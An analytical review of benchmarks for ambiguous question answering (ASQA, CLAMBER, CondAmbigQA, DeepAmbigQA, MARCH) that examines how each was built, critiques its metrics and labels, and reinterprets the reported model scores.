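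Much of ASQA's later use has little to do with ambiguity. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) made it part of ALCE, a benchmark in which a system has to cite passages for every statement and another model checks whether those passages support it. ALCE measures correctness on ASQA with STR-EM, under the name exact match recall.

With five retrieved passages, ChatGPT scored 40.4 for correctness and GPT-4 scored 41.3. Twenty passages raised GPT-4's score to 44.4. Retrieval limited the scores, since the top five passages contained only 56.8% of the short answers. ChatGPT scored 38.3 without any passages, so the five passages added only 2.1 points. But when Gao and colleagues added citations to those answers afterwards, the cited passages fully supported only 26.7% of the statements, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT was given the passages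 before answering.

*Disco-RAG* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that maps how retrieved passages relate to each other before a model writes its answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, got an exact match score of 38.2 with ordinary retrieval and 42.0 with this method. T5 got 41.0 in 2022 with a small fraction of the parameters. The comparison isn't like-for-like, because T5 had trained on ASQA and Llama hadn't been tuned for it. Still, the exact match scores show little of the progress models made in those four years, so they probably reflect retrieval and exact spelling more than the quality of the answer.

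*FineRef* (2026), a paper on correcting citations, still lists the 2023 scores of ChatGPT and GPT-4 as baselines. *Equipping Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Document Structure Awareness* (2025) uses ASQA as one of five retrieval tests and exact match as its primary measure.

Much higher scores come from Park, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *MARCH*, a paper mainly about ambiguous questions that take several steps to answer. They also ran three models from 2025 on ASQA. Their own method, CLARION, first decides whether a question is ambiguous and, if so, writes disambiguated questions. It then searches for evidence on each one, under instructions to cover every reading in the final answer. Each cell gives STR-EM, then Disambig-F1:

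| Method | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.0 / 36.6 | 66.9 / 34.8 | 70.6 / 35.6 |
| Ordinary retrieval | 83.1 / 41.3 | 76.9 / 39.3 | 67.8 / 34.9 |
| CLARION | 92.9 / 50.3 | 89.6 / 48.0 | 91.0 / 48.0 |

The STR-EM figures probably don't measure the same thing as the scores around 40 in the other papers. The models are newer, but Llama 3.3 70B got only 22.7 without retrieval in Liu and colleagues' tests. The sample also seems to be small. Of the 21 STR-EM figures that Park and colleagues report for ASQA, 18 are whole multiples of 1/510, which suggests that they scored 510 short answers. Since every question has at least two short answers, that would be at most 255 of the 948 questions in the development set.

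Systems clearly do better when told to cover every reading, and CLARION's Disambig-F1 is above the 39.0 scored by people who had only the question. It is still far below the annotators' 77.4, even though CLARION's answers contain nearly as many of the right strings as theirs. A long answer crammed with names and dates would produce that pattern, because the question-answering model used for scoring would struggle to match each one to the right reading.

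### What a high score shows

The reading model receives the disambiguated question instead of the ambiguous one the user typed, so a high Disambig-F1 means that somebody who knows exactly what they are asking could find their answer in the text.

Gao and colleagues give a sample answer, not intended as a criticism, to the question "When did the US break away from England?" It lists the declaration of independence on 2 July 1776, then the Treaty of Paris on 3 September 1783. The answer can score well because it includes both dates, but it reads like a short history and doesn't indicate that "break away" could mean either event. A user who wanted the legal end of British rule could mistakenly take the first date. Adding "It depends on what you mean by breaking away" would fix this but wouldn't raise the Disambig-F1 score.

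The annotators' instructions required a comprehensive answer to make the source of the ambiguity clear. In the 45-question study, judgements of comprehensiveness correlated at 0.96 with Disambig-F1. But the people in that study were told to explain the ambiguity, and T5 had learned from their answers, so the correlation may not hold for a model that has learned to include many facts in some other way.

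A bad response can more easily get a high score on STR-EM. "Do you mean Charles X or Louis Philippe I?" gets full marks because it names both answers, although it's a silly thing to ask someone who wants to know who the ruler was. A better question, "Do you mean before or after the July Revolution?", gets zero.

The other problem is that ASQA contains no unambiguous questions, so a system that treats every question as ambiguous never loses points for offering unnecessary alternatives. On AmbigNQ, a correct answer plus an invented alternative gets an F1 of 0.67 when the question has only one answer. About half of AmbigNQ's development questions have a single answer, so a habit that goes unpenalized on ASQA could annoy users on about half of their search queries.

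This also means that ASQA can't test CLARION's first step, deciding whether a question is ambiguous, since a detector that always output "ambiguous" would make no mistakes. Park and colleagues tried the system without the rewriting step, and then without the detection step as well. Removing detection raised or lowered STR-EM by less than 1.5 points, depending on the model.

The fix is to include questions that need no disambiguation, as Su and Cardie do. ASQA's scoring formulas could be applied to such questions unchanged, but the scoring would still need a penalty for invented readings, because Disambig-F1 measures only whether the expected answers are present.

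## CLAMBER: a test of recognising ambiguity and asking about it

Unlike ASQA, the CLAMBER benchmark includes clear questions, so a model loses points if it treats everything as ambiguous. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) assembled 5,782 ambiguous queries and 6,352 clear ones, 12,134 in total. They tested whether language models can tell the two kinds apart and ask a useful question about the ambiguous ones. Each query in their released data has a yes-or-no label, a category and, if it is ambiguous, a reference clarifying question.

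CLAMBER also covers more than factual questions. It includes requests for gift ideas, travel directions and small logic puzzles.

### Eight categories from seven datasets

Zhang and colleagues divide ambiguity into three dimensions. "Epistemic misalignment" covers queries that clash with what the model knows. "Linguistic ambiguity" covers words and pronouns that could refer to several things. "Aleatoric output" covers well-formed queries that leave out a detail the answer depends on. These split into eight categories:

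| Dimension | Category | Ambiguous query | What to ask | Source | Ambiguous queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic misalignment | Unfamiliar | Find the price of Samsung Chromecast. | Google Chromecast or Samsung Chromebook? | ALCUNA | 684 |
| Epistemic misalignment | Contradiction | Sort a sentence by a rule that the examples don't settle | Which rule? | AmbiTask | 600 |
| Linguistic ambiguity | Lexical | Tell me about the source of Nile. | The river or the board game? | AmbER, AmbiPun | 815 |
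| Linguistic ambiguity | Semantic | When did he land on the moon? | Who is "he"? | AmbiCoref | 400 |
| Aleatoric output | Whom | Suggest me some gifts for my mother. | What does she like? | AmbigNQ, Dolly | 762 |
| Aleatoric output | Where | Tell me how to reach New York. | Starting from where? | AmbigNQ, Dolly | 487 |
| Aleatoric output | When | How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup? | Which year? | AmbigNQ, Dolly | 779 |
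| Aleatoric output | What | Who played Thanos in Guardians of the Galaxy? | The TV series, film or game? | AmbigNQ, Dolly | 1,255 |

In one example from the contradiction category, "The critic is in the restaurant" is labelled X and "The butterfly is in the river" is labelled Y. X could stand for sentences that mention a human or for sentences that mention an indoor place, so "The boar is in the theatre" is Y under the first rule and X under the second.

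Each of the first four categories has its own clear queries. The last four share a pool of 3,884 clear queries, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to write one that belonged to just one of those categories. They labelled AmbigNQ questions with several answers as ambiguous and those with a single answer as clear, so an ambiguous question is wrongly labelled clear if the AmbigNQ crowdworkers found only one of its answers.

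GPT-4 did much of the writing for CLAMBER. For the lexical category, it received a name or word with several meanings and produced an ambiguous query, a clarifying question and a clear version of the query. Some of these queries are unrealistic, such as "What is the impact of being thrown?", whose reference clarifying question is whether the user means flying through the air or being confused. GPT-4 also wrote the clarifying questions for the unfamiliar category.

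GPT-4's role was oddest with Dolly, a collection of instructions for training language models. GPT-4 labelled each instruction as ambiguous or clear, but it was also prompted to rewrite clear instructions to leave out some detail. GPT-4 therefore removed some of the details that the instructions lack.

Zhang and colleagues used rule-based templates to generate the clarifying questions for the contradiction and semantic categories. For AmbigNQ questions, they took the clarifying questions from *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023), where InstructGPT drafted them and people edited them. For example, the clarifying question for AmbigNQ's *Drew Carey Show* question asks which of the four Kellys the user means.

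Five language experts, the only ones of eight candidates to pass a 50-item qualifying test, then checked the data. Four reviewed each item and the fifth settled differences. The team discarded items if serious disagreement remained after discussion. The experts saw the proposed label before giving their own view, which makes it easier to agree with the label, and the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. Two of the paper's authors later reviewed 400 items and judged 92.4% of the labels correct. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about one label in 13 is wrong.

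### Overall scores close to guessing

Zhang and colleagues tested five models from 2022 and 2023: ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo), Vicuna-13B, Llama 2 with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and a version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with further instruction training. In the basic prompt, they told the model to either answer the question or ask a clarifying question, beginning with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is".

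This is a cross between a judgement test and a behaviour test. The model has to respond to the question rather than judge whether it is ambiguous, but the prompt reminds it that it can ask for clarification, a reminder an ordinary user wouldn't give. *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs* (2025) reuses the prompts and counts a reply as a verdict of "ambiguous" if it includes a clarifying question.

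Zhang and colleagues tried the prompt with and without two worked examples, and with and without an analysis of the ambiguity before the verdict. They averaged the results over three wordings. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1:

| Model | Basic prompt | Analysis first | Two examples | Two examples with analysis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.3 / 53.5 | 57.4 / 56.9 | 51.7 / 49.3 | 53.6 / 51.4 | 54.3 / 52.8 |
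| Vicuna-13B | 50.6 / 40.0 | 54.8 / 51.1 | 50.3 / 36.6 | 53.5 / 52.2 | 52.3 / 45.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 55.5 / 51.0 | 51.0 / 36.8 | 46.6 / 35.1 | 52.2 / 45.2 | 51.3 / 42.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.4 / 34.3 | 53.1 / 40.3 | 46.7 / 39.6 | 54.9 / 45.4 | 51.3 / 39.9 |
| Llama 2 13B, instruction-trained | 45.7 / 43.6 | 45.6 / 45.3 | 47.1 / 47.0 | 46.0 / 42.3 | 46.1 / 44.6 |
| Always "ambiguous" | 50.0 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 33.3 | 50.0 / 33.3 |

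ChatGPT had the best average, with an accuracy of 54.25% and an F1 of 52.77. Its accuracy was only about four points higher than that of a system that labels every query ambiguous. With the basic prompt, Llama 2 70B labelled nearly every query ambiguous, and its scores imply that it recognised only about 1% of the clear ones. The other open models also labelled most queries ambiguous, though less consistently.

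Adding examples didn't help much. ChatGPT did worse with two examples than with none, and needed about 12 to beat the basic prompt. One of the examples is a little doubtful, because it presents "Who played michael myers in rob zombie's movie?" as clear, but the accompanying analysis mentions two films and describes Tyler Mane as the actor who "primarily" played the role.

### Confidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the models were more confident when they were right. They took four answers per query and estimated confidence from how well the answers agreed. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share of correct verdicts, calculated over groups of verdicts with similar confidence. For example, a model that is 80% confident in every verdict and right 80% of the time has an ECE of zero.

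The paper warns that examples and prior analysis can make small models overconfident. The evidence comes mostly from one model, Llama 2 13B, whose expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 28.5 to 45.1 with analysis and to 44.1 with examples. Examples also raised Vicuna's ECE slightly, from 21.5 to 25.7. ECE fell in every other case, and ChatGPT's dropped from 29.7 to 16.3 with analysis and to 13.4 with examples.

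But a lower ECE isn't much of an achievement here. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one appears in at least half of the four answers, so confidence can't fall below 50%. If accuracy is also about 50%, ECE mainly measures how consistently a model gives the same verdict on a query. Llama 2 70B gave nearly every query the same verdict and had an ECE of 48.2. A model that flipped a coin for each answer would have a much lower ECE.

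AUROC is more informative. Zhang and colleagues used it to measure how often a correct verdict had higher confidence than a wrong one. It ranged from 44 to 57 on a scale of 100, so a model's confidence was almost useless for predicting whether it was right.

### What the category scores hide

Zhang and colleagues report running these tests on a sample of 3,600 queries, but their counts per category add up to 3,200: 200 ambiguous queries in each of the eight categories, 200 clear ones in each of the first four, and 800 clear ones that the last four share. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *TIPS*, also worked with 3,200 CLAMBER queries, so 3,600 is probably a mistake.

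Half of the sample is ambiguous, but only a fifth of the queries in each of the last four categories are. Always answering "unambiguous" would therefore be right 80% of the time in those categories. No model in any of the paper's tables does better than 68.8%. These are ChatGPT's scores with two examples:

| Category | Accuracy | F1 | Best constant answer, accuracy | Best constant answer, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
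| Contradiction | 39.0 | 28.1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Unfamiliar | 60.0 | 59.7 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Lexical | 58.8 | 58.1 | 50 | 33.3 |
| Semantic | 50.8 | 49.3 | 50 | 33.3 |
| What | 65.4 | 50.5 | 80 | 44.4 |
| Whom | 68.8 | 57.5 | 80 | 44.4 |
| When | 65.0 | 49.7 | 80 | 44.4 |
| Where | 63.1 | 45.2 | 80 | 44.4 |

The F1 scores for constant answers are calculated as macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes. The paper describes its F1 as weighted by class size. With that weighting, always answering "unambiguous" would score 71.1 in the last four categories and easily beat ChatGPT. But the paper's printed scores only fit macro-F1. For example, Llama 2 70B called nearly everything ambiguous and scored about 18 in these categories, where always answering "ambiguous" gives a macro-F1 of 16.7 and a weighted F1 of 6.7.

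Zhang and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT performs better than the smaller models on missing details, especially in the "whom" category. However, a model's accuracy and macro-F1 together determine roughly how many queries of each kind it got right. For "where", ChatGPT's scores fit only if it got about 30 of the 200 ambiguous queries and 600 of the 800 clear ones right. It therefore asked for clarification on about 15% of the queries that lacked a place and 25% of the clear ones.

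The same calculation gives 25% for "when", 26% for "what" and 43% for "whom". For the clear queries, it gives 25% in all four categories, as expected, because the categories share those queries. So ChatGPT could tell ambiguous queries from clear ones only in the "whom" category. It was more accurate than the smaller models because it asked less often and most of the queries were clear.

ChatGPT did worst on the contradiction category, with an accuracy of 39% on 400 queries. Zhang and colleagues report that 81.97% of its errors there were ambiguous queries that it treated as clear. That is 200 of its 244 errors, which means it missed all 200 ambiguous queries in the category. They suggest that its training led it to answer even when a query was ambiguous.

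The category is also badly constructed. The template for ambiguous puzzles begins by listing two possible word categories, while the template for clear ones states the rule straight away. A program that searched for the word "either" could probably get a perfect score without understanding the puzzle.

For the semantic category, the paper reports that all the models struggle to use context to work out what a pronoun refers to, but the scores are weak evidence for this. Under several prompts, both standard Llama 2 models got exactly 50.00% accuracy and an F1 of 33.33 because they gave every query the same verdict. The scores don't show why they did so.

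The labels may also be part of the problem. The paper's ambiguous example is "Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food", followed by a question about who asked. Most readers would probably pick Joshua. Its unambiguous example is "Matthew made Joshua a square pizza before he submitted the order", but it is at least as hard to tell who submitted the order. A model that matched most readers' judgments would get this pair wrong, though one pair can't show how common such labels are.

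ChatGPT's best result was on lexical ambiguity, where asking for an analysis before the answer raised its accuracy from 53.5% to 74.0%. The same prompt barely changed its score on pronouns.

### The clarifying questions

The second task was to ask a good question about each ambiguous query. Zhang and colleagues scored the questions with BERTScore, which uses a language model to measure how similar a question is in meaning to the reference question. Three human annotators also judged whether each question would help resolve the ambiguity, and they agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was above 0.70 in every category).

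The annotators found 50% of ChatGPT's questions helpful on average, compared with 23 to 36% for the other models. ChatGPT's average BERTScore was 30.6 (the paper prints 31.3, which doesn't match the average of its four settings), compared with 21.0 for Vicuna, the next best. Examples with analysis raised the share of helpful questions from 46% to 53% but slightly lowered ChatGPT's accuracy at recognising ambiguity.

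For the error analysis, Zhang and colleagues sampled 50 unhelpful ChatGPT questions from each category and sorted them into four groups. Here is one of their examples for each, with the longer questions paraphrased:

| Error | Query | What ChatGPT asked | What the reference asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong aspect | The dry mass of a seed of "Dicent canadensis" | An average seed of *Dicentra canadensis*, or a particular one? | Is the name a species or a misspelling? |
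| Too vague | "What is the impact of being thrown?" | In what context or situation? | Physically thrown, or confused? |
| Too specific | "Give me the steps to purchase a new pair of shoes." | Which specific steps? | Online or offline? |
| Generation error | "What are some common symptoms of someone who is moped?" | Only a "#" | Someone who feels gloomy, or a motorbike? |

For queries with missing details, the main error was asking about the wrong aspect, at 52% on average. Vague and overly specific questions were the main errors in the other categories. Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to models not detecting gaps in their knowledge. That may explain the plant example, where ChatGPT silently corrected the name to that of a real species, but it doesn't explain the shoes example. "In what context or situation?" also seems a reasonable reply to a question about being thrown.

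### Is all of this ambiguity?

If a question is ambiguous when it has two or more readings with different correct answers, several of CLAMBER's categories fit badly.

Most of the unfamiliar category fails this test. "What is the latitude of the habitat of inyidiidae?" is about an invented animal, so it has one reading and no answer. The reference reply is a request for more information about "inyidiidae", but the best reply would be "I don't know of any such animal", which the prompt doesn't include as an option. The Samsung Chromecast is a better example, because the user has probably mixed up two real products with different prices.

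The practical reason to include invented names is that a model may respond to an unfamiliar name by answering about something that sounds similar, which a clarifying question would prevent. With real names, a query's label would depend on which names are familiar to the model. Zhang and colleagues avoided this by using invented names, which are unfamiliar to every model. These queries test whether a model detects gaps in its knowledge, which is useful but different from detecting that a question has two readings.

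The contradiction category has the opposite problem. The puzzle about the boar is ambiguous by the ordinary definition, because two rules fit the examples and give different answers, but it isn't a factual question. Despite the category's name, nothing in the puzzle is contradictory.

A request for gift ideas for a mother has one reading and many acceptable answers, and a list of ten suggestions would satisfy most people. CLAMBER counts answering such a request directly as a mistake. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) proposes a definition that would exclude the request, since it calls a query ambiguous only if it has valid answers that can't all hold under one interpretation.

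CLAMBER's overall accuracy therefore measures several abilities at once, and a model could raise its score by getting better at recognising made-up animals. The queries from AmbigNQ are the closest to open-domain question answering, but Zhang and colleagues don't score them separately from the Dolly instructions.

### Newer models

More recent models do only slightly better. In *CLAIM*, Yang, Zhao and Dou (2026) tested seven open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 without examples. They also tested their own model CLAIM and the earlier ClariLM, both of which have 8 billion parameters and were trained to decide when to ask. The last column gives the share of clarifying questions that another language model judged to address the right missing information.

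| Model | Accuracy | F1, ambiguous class | Asked about the right thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.9 | 55.6 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.1 | 58.2 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.3 | 63.7 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8 | 62.2 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 57.9 | 58.6 | 60.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.2 | 63.0 | 61.3 |
| ClariLM | 64.2 | 67.6 | 62.9 |
| CLAIM | 65.2 | 68.1 | 63.7 |
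| Always "ambiguous" | 48–50 | 65–67 | – |

The F1 here appears to cover only the ambiguous class, so it isn't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' figures. Always answering "ambiguous" would give an F1 of 65 on the full dataset and 67 on a balanced sample. None of the seven general models reaches that, and the two trained ones barely exceed it.

Larger models ask better clarifying questions but are only slightly better at deciding when to ask them. From Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B, the share of questions about the right thing doubles, while accuracy at deciding whether to ask rises by less than five points. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, asks questions almost as good as CLAIM's, but its accuracy is seven points lower.

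CLAIM learned from about 10,000 examples that other language models had labelled, using both disagreement between models' answers and a direct judgement of whether the query was complete. Yang and colleagues also trained versions on each signal alone, which scored 48.6% and 51.4% on CLAMBER, about the same as guessing. A version trained on both scored 62.0%, and reinforcement learning then added another three points.

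Jiang and colleagues tested newer models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 from 2026, on the harder task of naming which of the eight categories a query belongs to, or calling it clear. The best macro-F1 from prompting was 45.3, from Gemma 4 31B with examples and reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B got 13.8 without examples, and calling every query clear would give 7.4. Neither team tested a leading proprietary model such as GPT-5.5.

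Jiang and colleagues also trained classifiers on measurements of the models' internal states. Across eight models, the classifiers identified every contradiction query and at least 90% of the semantic ones, but only 27 to 33% of the clear queries. They assigned the other clear queries to an ambiguity category. One likely explanation is that the classifiers learned to recognise the format of each source dataset, because half of the clear queries come from the same sources as the contradiction, unfamiliar, lexical and semantic ones and often resemble them.

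## Datasets built with language models and knowledge graphs

AmbigNQ and ASQA depend on people noticing every reading of a question, but people miss many. When ASQA's annotators saw only the question, their answers contained about half of the reference answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *CondAmbigQA* that human labels also carry the annotators' biases. In the paper's first version, they attribute these biases to differences in what annotators know and call listing every reading "inherently infeasible".

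Labelling by hand is also slow. Li and colleagues first estimated that a complex question takes 15 to 20 minutes, and later raised this to 30 minutes or more. At the higher estimate, 2,000 questions would take at least 1,000 hours. With GPT-4o writing the drafts, they needed about 150 hours and $1,000 in fees.

### CondAmbigQA: GPT-4o drafts and people revise

CondAmbigQA contains 2,000 questions, each with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and a list of entries. Each entry has an answer, the passages that support it, and a condition, the context in which the answer is correct. For "Who was the king of England in 1688?", the answer is James II before the Glorious Revolution and William III after it.

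The questions began as Google searches and came to CondAmbigQA through AmbigNQ and ASQA. Li and colleagues name the ASQA portion of Gao and colleagues' citation benchmark as their source. But they say that portion has 948 questions, so more than half of CondAmbigQA's 2,000 must come from elsewhere, presumably from the rest of ASQA. They used GPT-4o to remove questions whose readings didn't lead to meaningfully different answers.

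Take "Which is bigger Kansas City or St. Louis?" GPT-4o gets the question and the retrieved passages, and drafts every interpretation that the passages support. The annotators (four PhD students and two research assistants) use further prompts to make it explain how the ambiguity changes the answer and rate the evidence. They reject drafts that need work and send back comments. The finished item has two entries:

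| Condition | Answer |
|---|---|
| Comparing metropolitan areas | St. Louis, with over 2.8 million people against 2.2 million |
| Comparing the cities proper | Kansas City, with almost 480,000 people by 2017 |

The annotators could keep 40% of GPT-4o's first drafts unchanged. After two more rounds of comments, they were satisfied with 85%.

The entries may be incomplete. "Bigger" could also refer to land area, and "Kansas City" could also mean the smaller city in Kansas. GPT-4o was instructed not to use outside knowledge, so it was unlikely to include an interpretation that the retrieved passages don't mention.

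The method also doesn't seem to find more readings than crowdworkers did. GPT-4o's test answers average 1.74 entries per question, 0.17 fewer than the references, which therefore average 1.91. An ambiguous question needs at least two, so some of the 2,000 questions must have only one. AmbigNQ's ambiguous development questions average about 2.8 answers, even if "four or more" counts as four. Some of the difference presumably comes from merging readings that barely differ.

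Other entries are ambiguous only under an unlikely reading of the question. For "When did the show Last Man Standing start?", one answer is 11 October 2011, when the sitcom premiered on ABC. The other is 28 September 2018, when it moved to Fox for its seventh season, which is a date few people asking the question would want.

### Scoring the conditions

In the main test, a model gets the question and passages and has to list up to five conditions, with an answer and citations for each. For the condition score and the answer score, another language model compares the output with the reference, checking for contradictions and heavily penalising omissions. On 20 examples, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.88 for conditions and 0.83 for answers. The third score is:

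citation score = citations that match the reference / all citations the model gave

Li and colleagues describe this as focused on recall, but it's precision. A model that cites a single correct passage gets full marks.

They describe the combined score as a weighted average with penalties for too many or too few entries, and especially for giving only one. That penalty would be the most direct punishment for ignoring ambiguity. But every combined score they print is the plain average of the other three, to within rounding, so any penalty must already be inside those three. Here are six of the eight models:

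| Model | Condition | Answer | Citation | Combined | Entries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.552 | 0.558 | 0.875 | 0.662 | 1.74 |
| GLM4-Plus | 0.302 | 0.420 | 0.441 | 0.388 | 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.235 | 0.287 | 0.558 | 0.360 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.245 | 0.293 | 0.501 | 0.346 | 2.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.232 | 0.252 | 0.306 | 0.264 | 2.85 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.170 | 0.203 | 0.217 | 0.197 | 2.06 |

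GPT-4o scores far higher than the other models, but it also drafted the references, so its answers are more likely to resemble them. Li and colleagues say that the combined score encourages models to match GPT-4o's behaviour. Most of the other models are small open models, so the results don't show how much of GPT-4o's lead comes from this advantage and how much from its greater ability.

Li and colleagues' main claim is that models answer better when they reason about conditions. Averaged over the eight models, the answer score was 0.16 with no passages, 0.20 with passages and an ordinary prompt, 0.32 when the prompt also asked for conditions, and 0.39 when it supplied the annotators' conditions. For GPT-4o, passages alone added only 0.01, while asking for conditions added 0.30.

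A simpler explanation is that, with the ordinary prompt, a model is asked for an answer but is scored on several. A model that gives one good answer loses points for omissions. Requesting up to five conditions fixes that, whether or not conditions help the model reason. The last step is also doubtful, because the annotators' conditions often contain the answer. For example, the condition for metropolitan areas includes the fact that Greater St. Louis is larger.

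CondAmbigQA gives credit for explaining the conditions each answer depends on, unlike AmbigNQ's answers-only score. But the model is prompted to look for these conditions, so the test can't measure whether it would mention them to an ordinary user. The required format also doesn't allow a clarifying question.

### DeepAmbigQA: questions from a knowledge graph

Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) generate both the questions and the answers in *DEEPAMBIGQA* from Wikidata, a knowledge graph, which is a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a film and its director. The dataset has 1,800 ambiguous questions and 1,800 clear ones, all of which take at least two steps to answer.

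The ambiguity always comes from a shared name. Ji and colleagues took the names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the different things that a name such as *Heat* can refer to. A program then builds a plan from seven operations, including following a link, filtering a list, intersecting two lists, and grouping and counting. One plan finds the cast of *City of God* and then the films they directed.

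The program runs the plan once for each film titled *City of God*. It returns two films for the 2002 film, including *The Dead Girl's Feast*, and four others for the 2011 film, including *Lucifer*. GPT-5-mini turns the plan into the question "Which films were directed by one of the cast members of City of God?" It also screens out plans that make no sense and questions that don't match their answers. Ambiguous questions in the dataset have an average of 3.3 readings and 10.3 answers.

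This procedure comes closest to guaranteeing that every reading is included. If the disambiguation page lists every film and Wikidata has every cast member, the program finds every answer. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that Wikidata has gaps and can be out of date, and that they cover only ambiguous names, not uncertainty about dates or intentions.

That second limit also affects the clear questions. One of them asks which actors have appeared in at least three Quentin Tarantino feature films. GPT-5 gave two lists, partly because the two volumes of *Kill Bill* could count as one film or two, and Uma Thurman is only on the longer list. The question is ambiguous by the ordinary definition, but Ji and colleagues' method can't detect the ambiguity because no name in the question refers to more than one thing.

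The dataset also excludes readings with an empty answer. The instructions for the human check include a sample question about which actors from *King Kong* later starred in superhero movies. Under these instructions, a list with the 1976 and 2005 films is acceptable, but one that adds the 1933 film is not, because none of that film's actors later starred in a superhero movie. Someone who meant the 1933 film would still want to know that the answer is "none".

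Three annotators reviewed 90 questions of each kind. They judged 91.2% of the ambiguous questions correct, with a kappa of only 0.53. To save effort, they checked only whether each film or other entity listed for these questions led to at least one answer, not the answers themselves, so they would not have noticed if a film was missing from the list.

The annotators also gave the ambiguous questions 2.91 out of 3 for naturalness. The instructions define naturalness as fluency, and their example of a bad question has its words in the wrong order, so the score doesn't show that people would ask these questions. "Which genres are shared by Americano and Sleepless in Seattle?" is fluent, but it's hard to imagine anyone searching for that.

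### Finding every answer

Ji and colleagues score precision, recall and exact match, which requires all the correct answers and no others. The models could search Wikipedia as often as they liked. Each cell gives precision, recall and exact match:

| Model | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 / 0.21 / 0.01 | 0.83 / 0.40 / 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.85 / 0.39 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.12 |
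| GPT-5-mini | 0.87 / 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.90 / 0.64 / 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.91 / 0.48 / 0.13 | 0.93 / 0.71 / 0.21 |
| GPT-5, listing readings first | 0.90 / 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.93 / 0.74 / 0.23 |

GPT-5, the strongest model tested, gave mostly correct answers, but it found fewer than half of the correct answers to ambiguous questions. Its answers matched the complete set exactly for only 13% of these questions. Exact match is a harsh measure for long lists, though. A system with an independent 90% chance of finding each of ten answers would find all ten only 35% of the time.

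Recall is more informative about ambiguity. If all the readings had equally many answers, perfectly answering one of 3.3 readings would give a recall of about 0.30, so GPT-5 must often have covered more than one. The two halves of the dataset contain different questions, so the drop from 0.71 to 0.48 doesn't isolate the effect of ambiguity. But the ambiguous questions take slightly fewer steps and involve about half as many entities, which should make them easier.

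In the last row of the table, GPT-5 wrote out the possible readings from memory before searching, which raised its recall on ambiguous questions by 0.13. Rewriting the question first had worked less well for Min and colleagues in 2020, but GPT-5 has presumably learned about many films that share a title during training.

Even without that step, the prompt included an instruction to list each plausible reading separately and an example about the *King Kong* remakes. DeepAmbigQA therefore tests whether a model can find the answers after a strong hint that there may be several readings, and a model that asked a clarifying question instead would score zero.

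### MARCH: four models have to agree

Park and colleagues built MARCH from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer. They had four language models check the questions for three types of ambiguity, and a question kept a label only if all four agreed. GPT-4.1 then wrote disambiguated questions and answered them from Wikipedia, and the other three models all had to approve the result. That left 2,209 questions, each with exactly two readings.

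One example asks for the best-selling pickup sold by the company that makes the "Mustang". The company could be Ford, which makes the Mustang car and whose best-selling pickup is an F-Series truck. It could also be Fender, which makes the Mustang guitar, and "pickup" could then mean the part of a guitar that senses the strings. A system that chooses Ford in the first step misses this second meaning of "pickup".

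Requiring agreement among the four models excludes one model's mistakes, but also any ambiguity that one of them misses. Tang and colleagues give the example of a model with information about only the 2016 film of *The Jungle Book*, which therefore has one answer to a question that has at least two. They found that larger models recognise more of the possible answers. MARCH is therefore probably biased towards ambiguity that models easily recognise, and its limit of two readings excludes any third.

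All four models found "constraint" ambiguity in 11,703 of MuSiQue's 24,834 questions. Park and colleagues define this type as a question so specific that a broader one would fit the user's intent better, which is different from having two readings. This type makes up a third of the final questions. Five people checked 60 questions and judged everything valid in about 90% of them, but they did not have to say whether a reading was missing.

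MARCH uses ASQA's metrics, STR-EM and Disambig-F1, so systems get credit for finding both answers but no separate credit for explaining the ambiguity. The best system, CLARION with Qwen3-235B, scored 38.7 on STR-EM and 28.4 on Disambig-F1. Two people with web access scored 73 and 62 on a sample of 60 questions. The STR-EM scores need some caution because few systems will reproduce a long answer word for word. Park and colleagues meant to limit short answers to ten tokens, but by their statistics a quarter have 15 or more.

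### Complete labels or natural questions

DeepAmbigQA can have nearly complete labels because its questions and answers are generated together from the database. CondAmbigQA uses questions from real users, so its builders had to work out afterwards what each one could mean, without a complete list of meanings to check against. MARCH has neither nearly complete labels nor real users' questions, because it is based on MuSiQue, whose questions are combinations of simpler ones. However, Park and colleagues found that real users do ask ambiguous questions that need several steps, counting 277 (13%) among 2,085 questions from chatbot logs.

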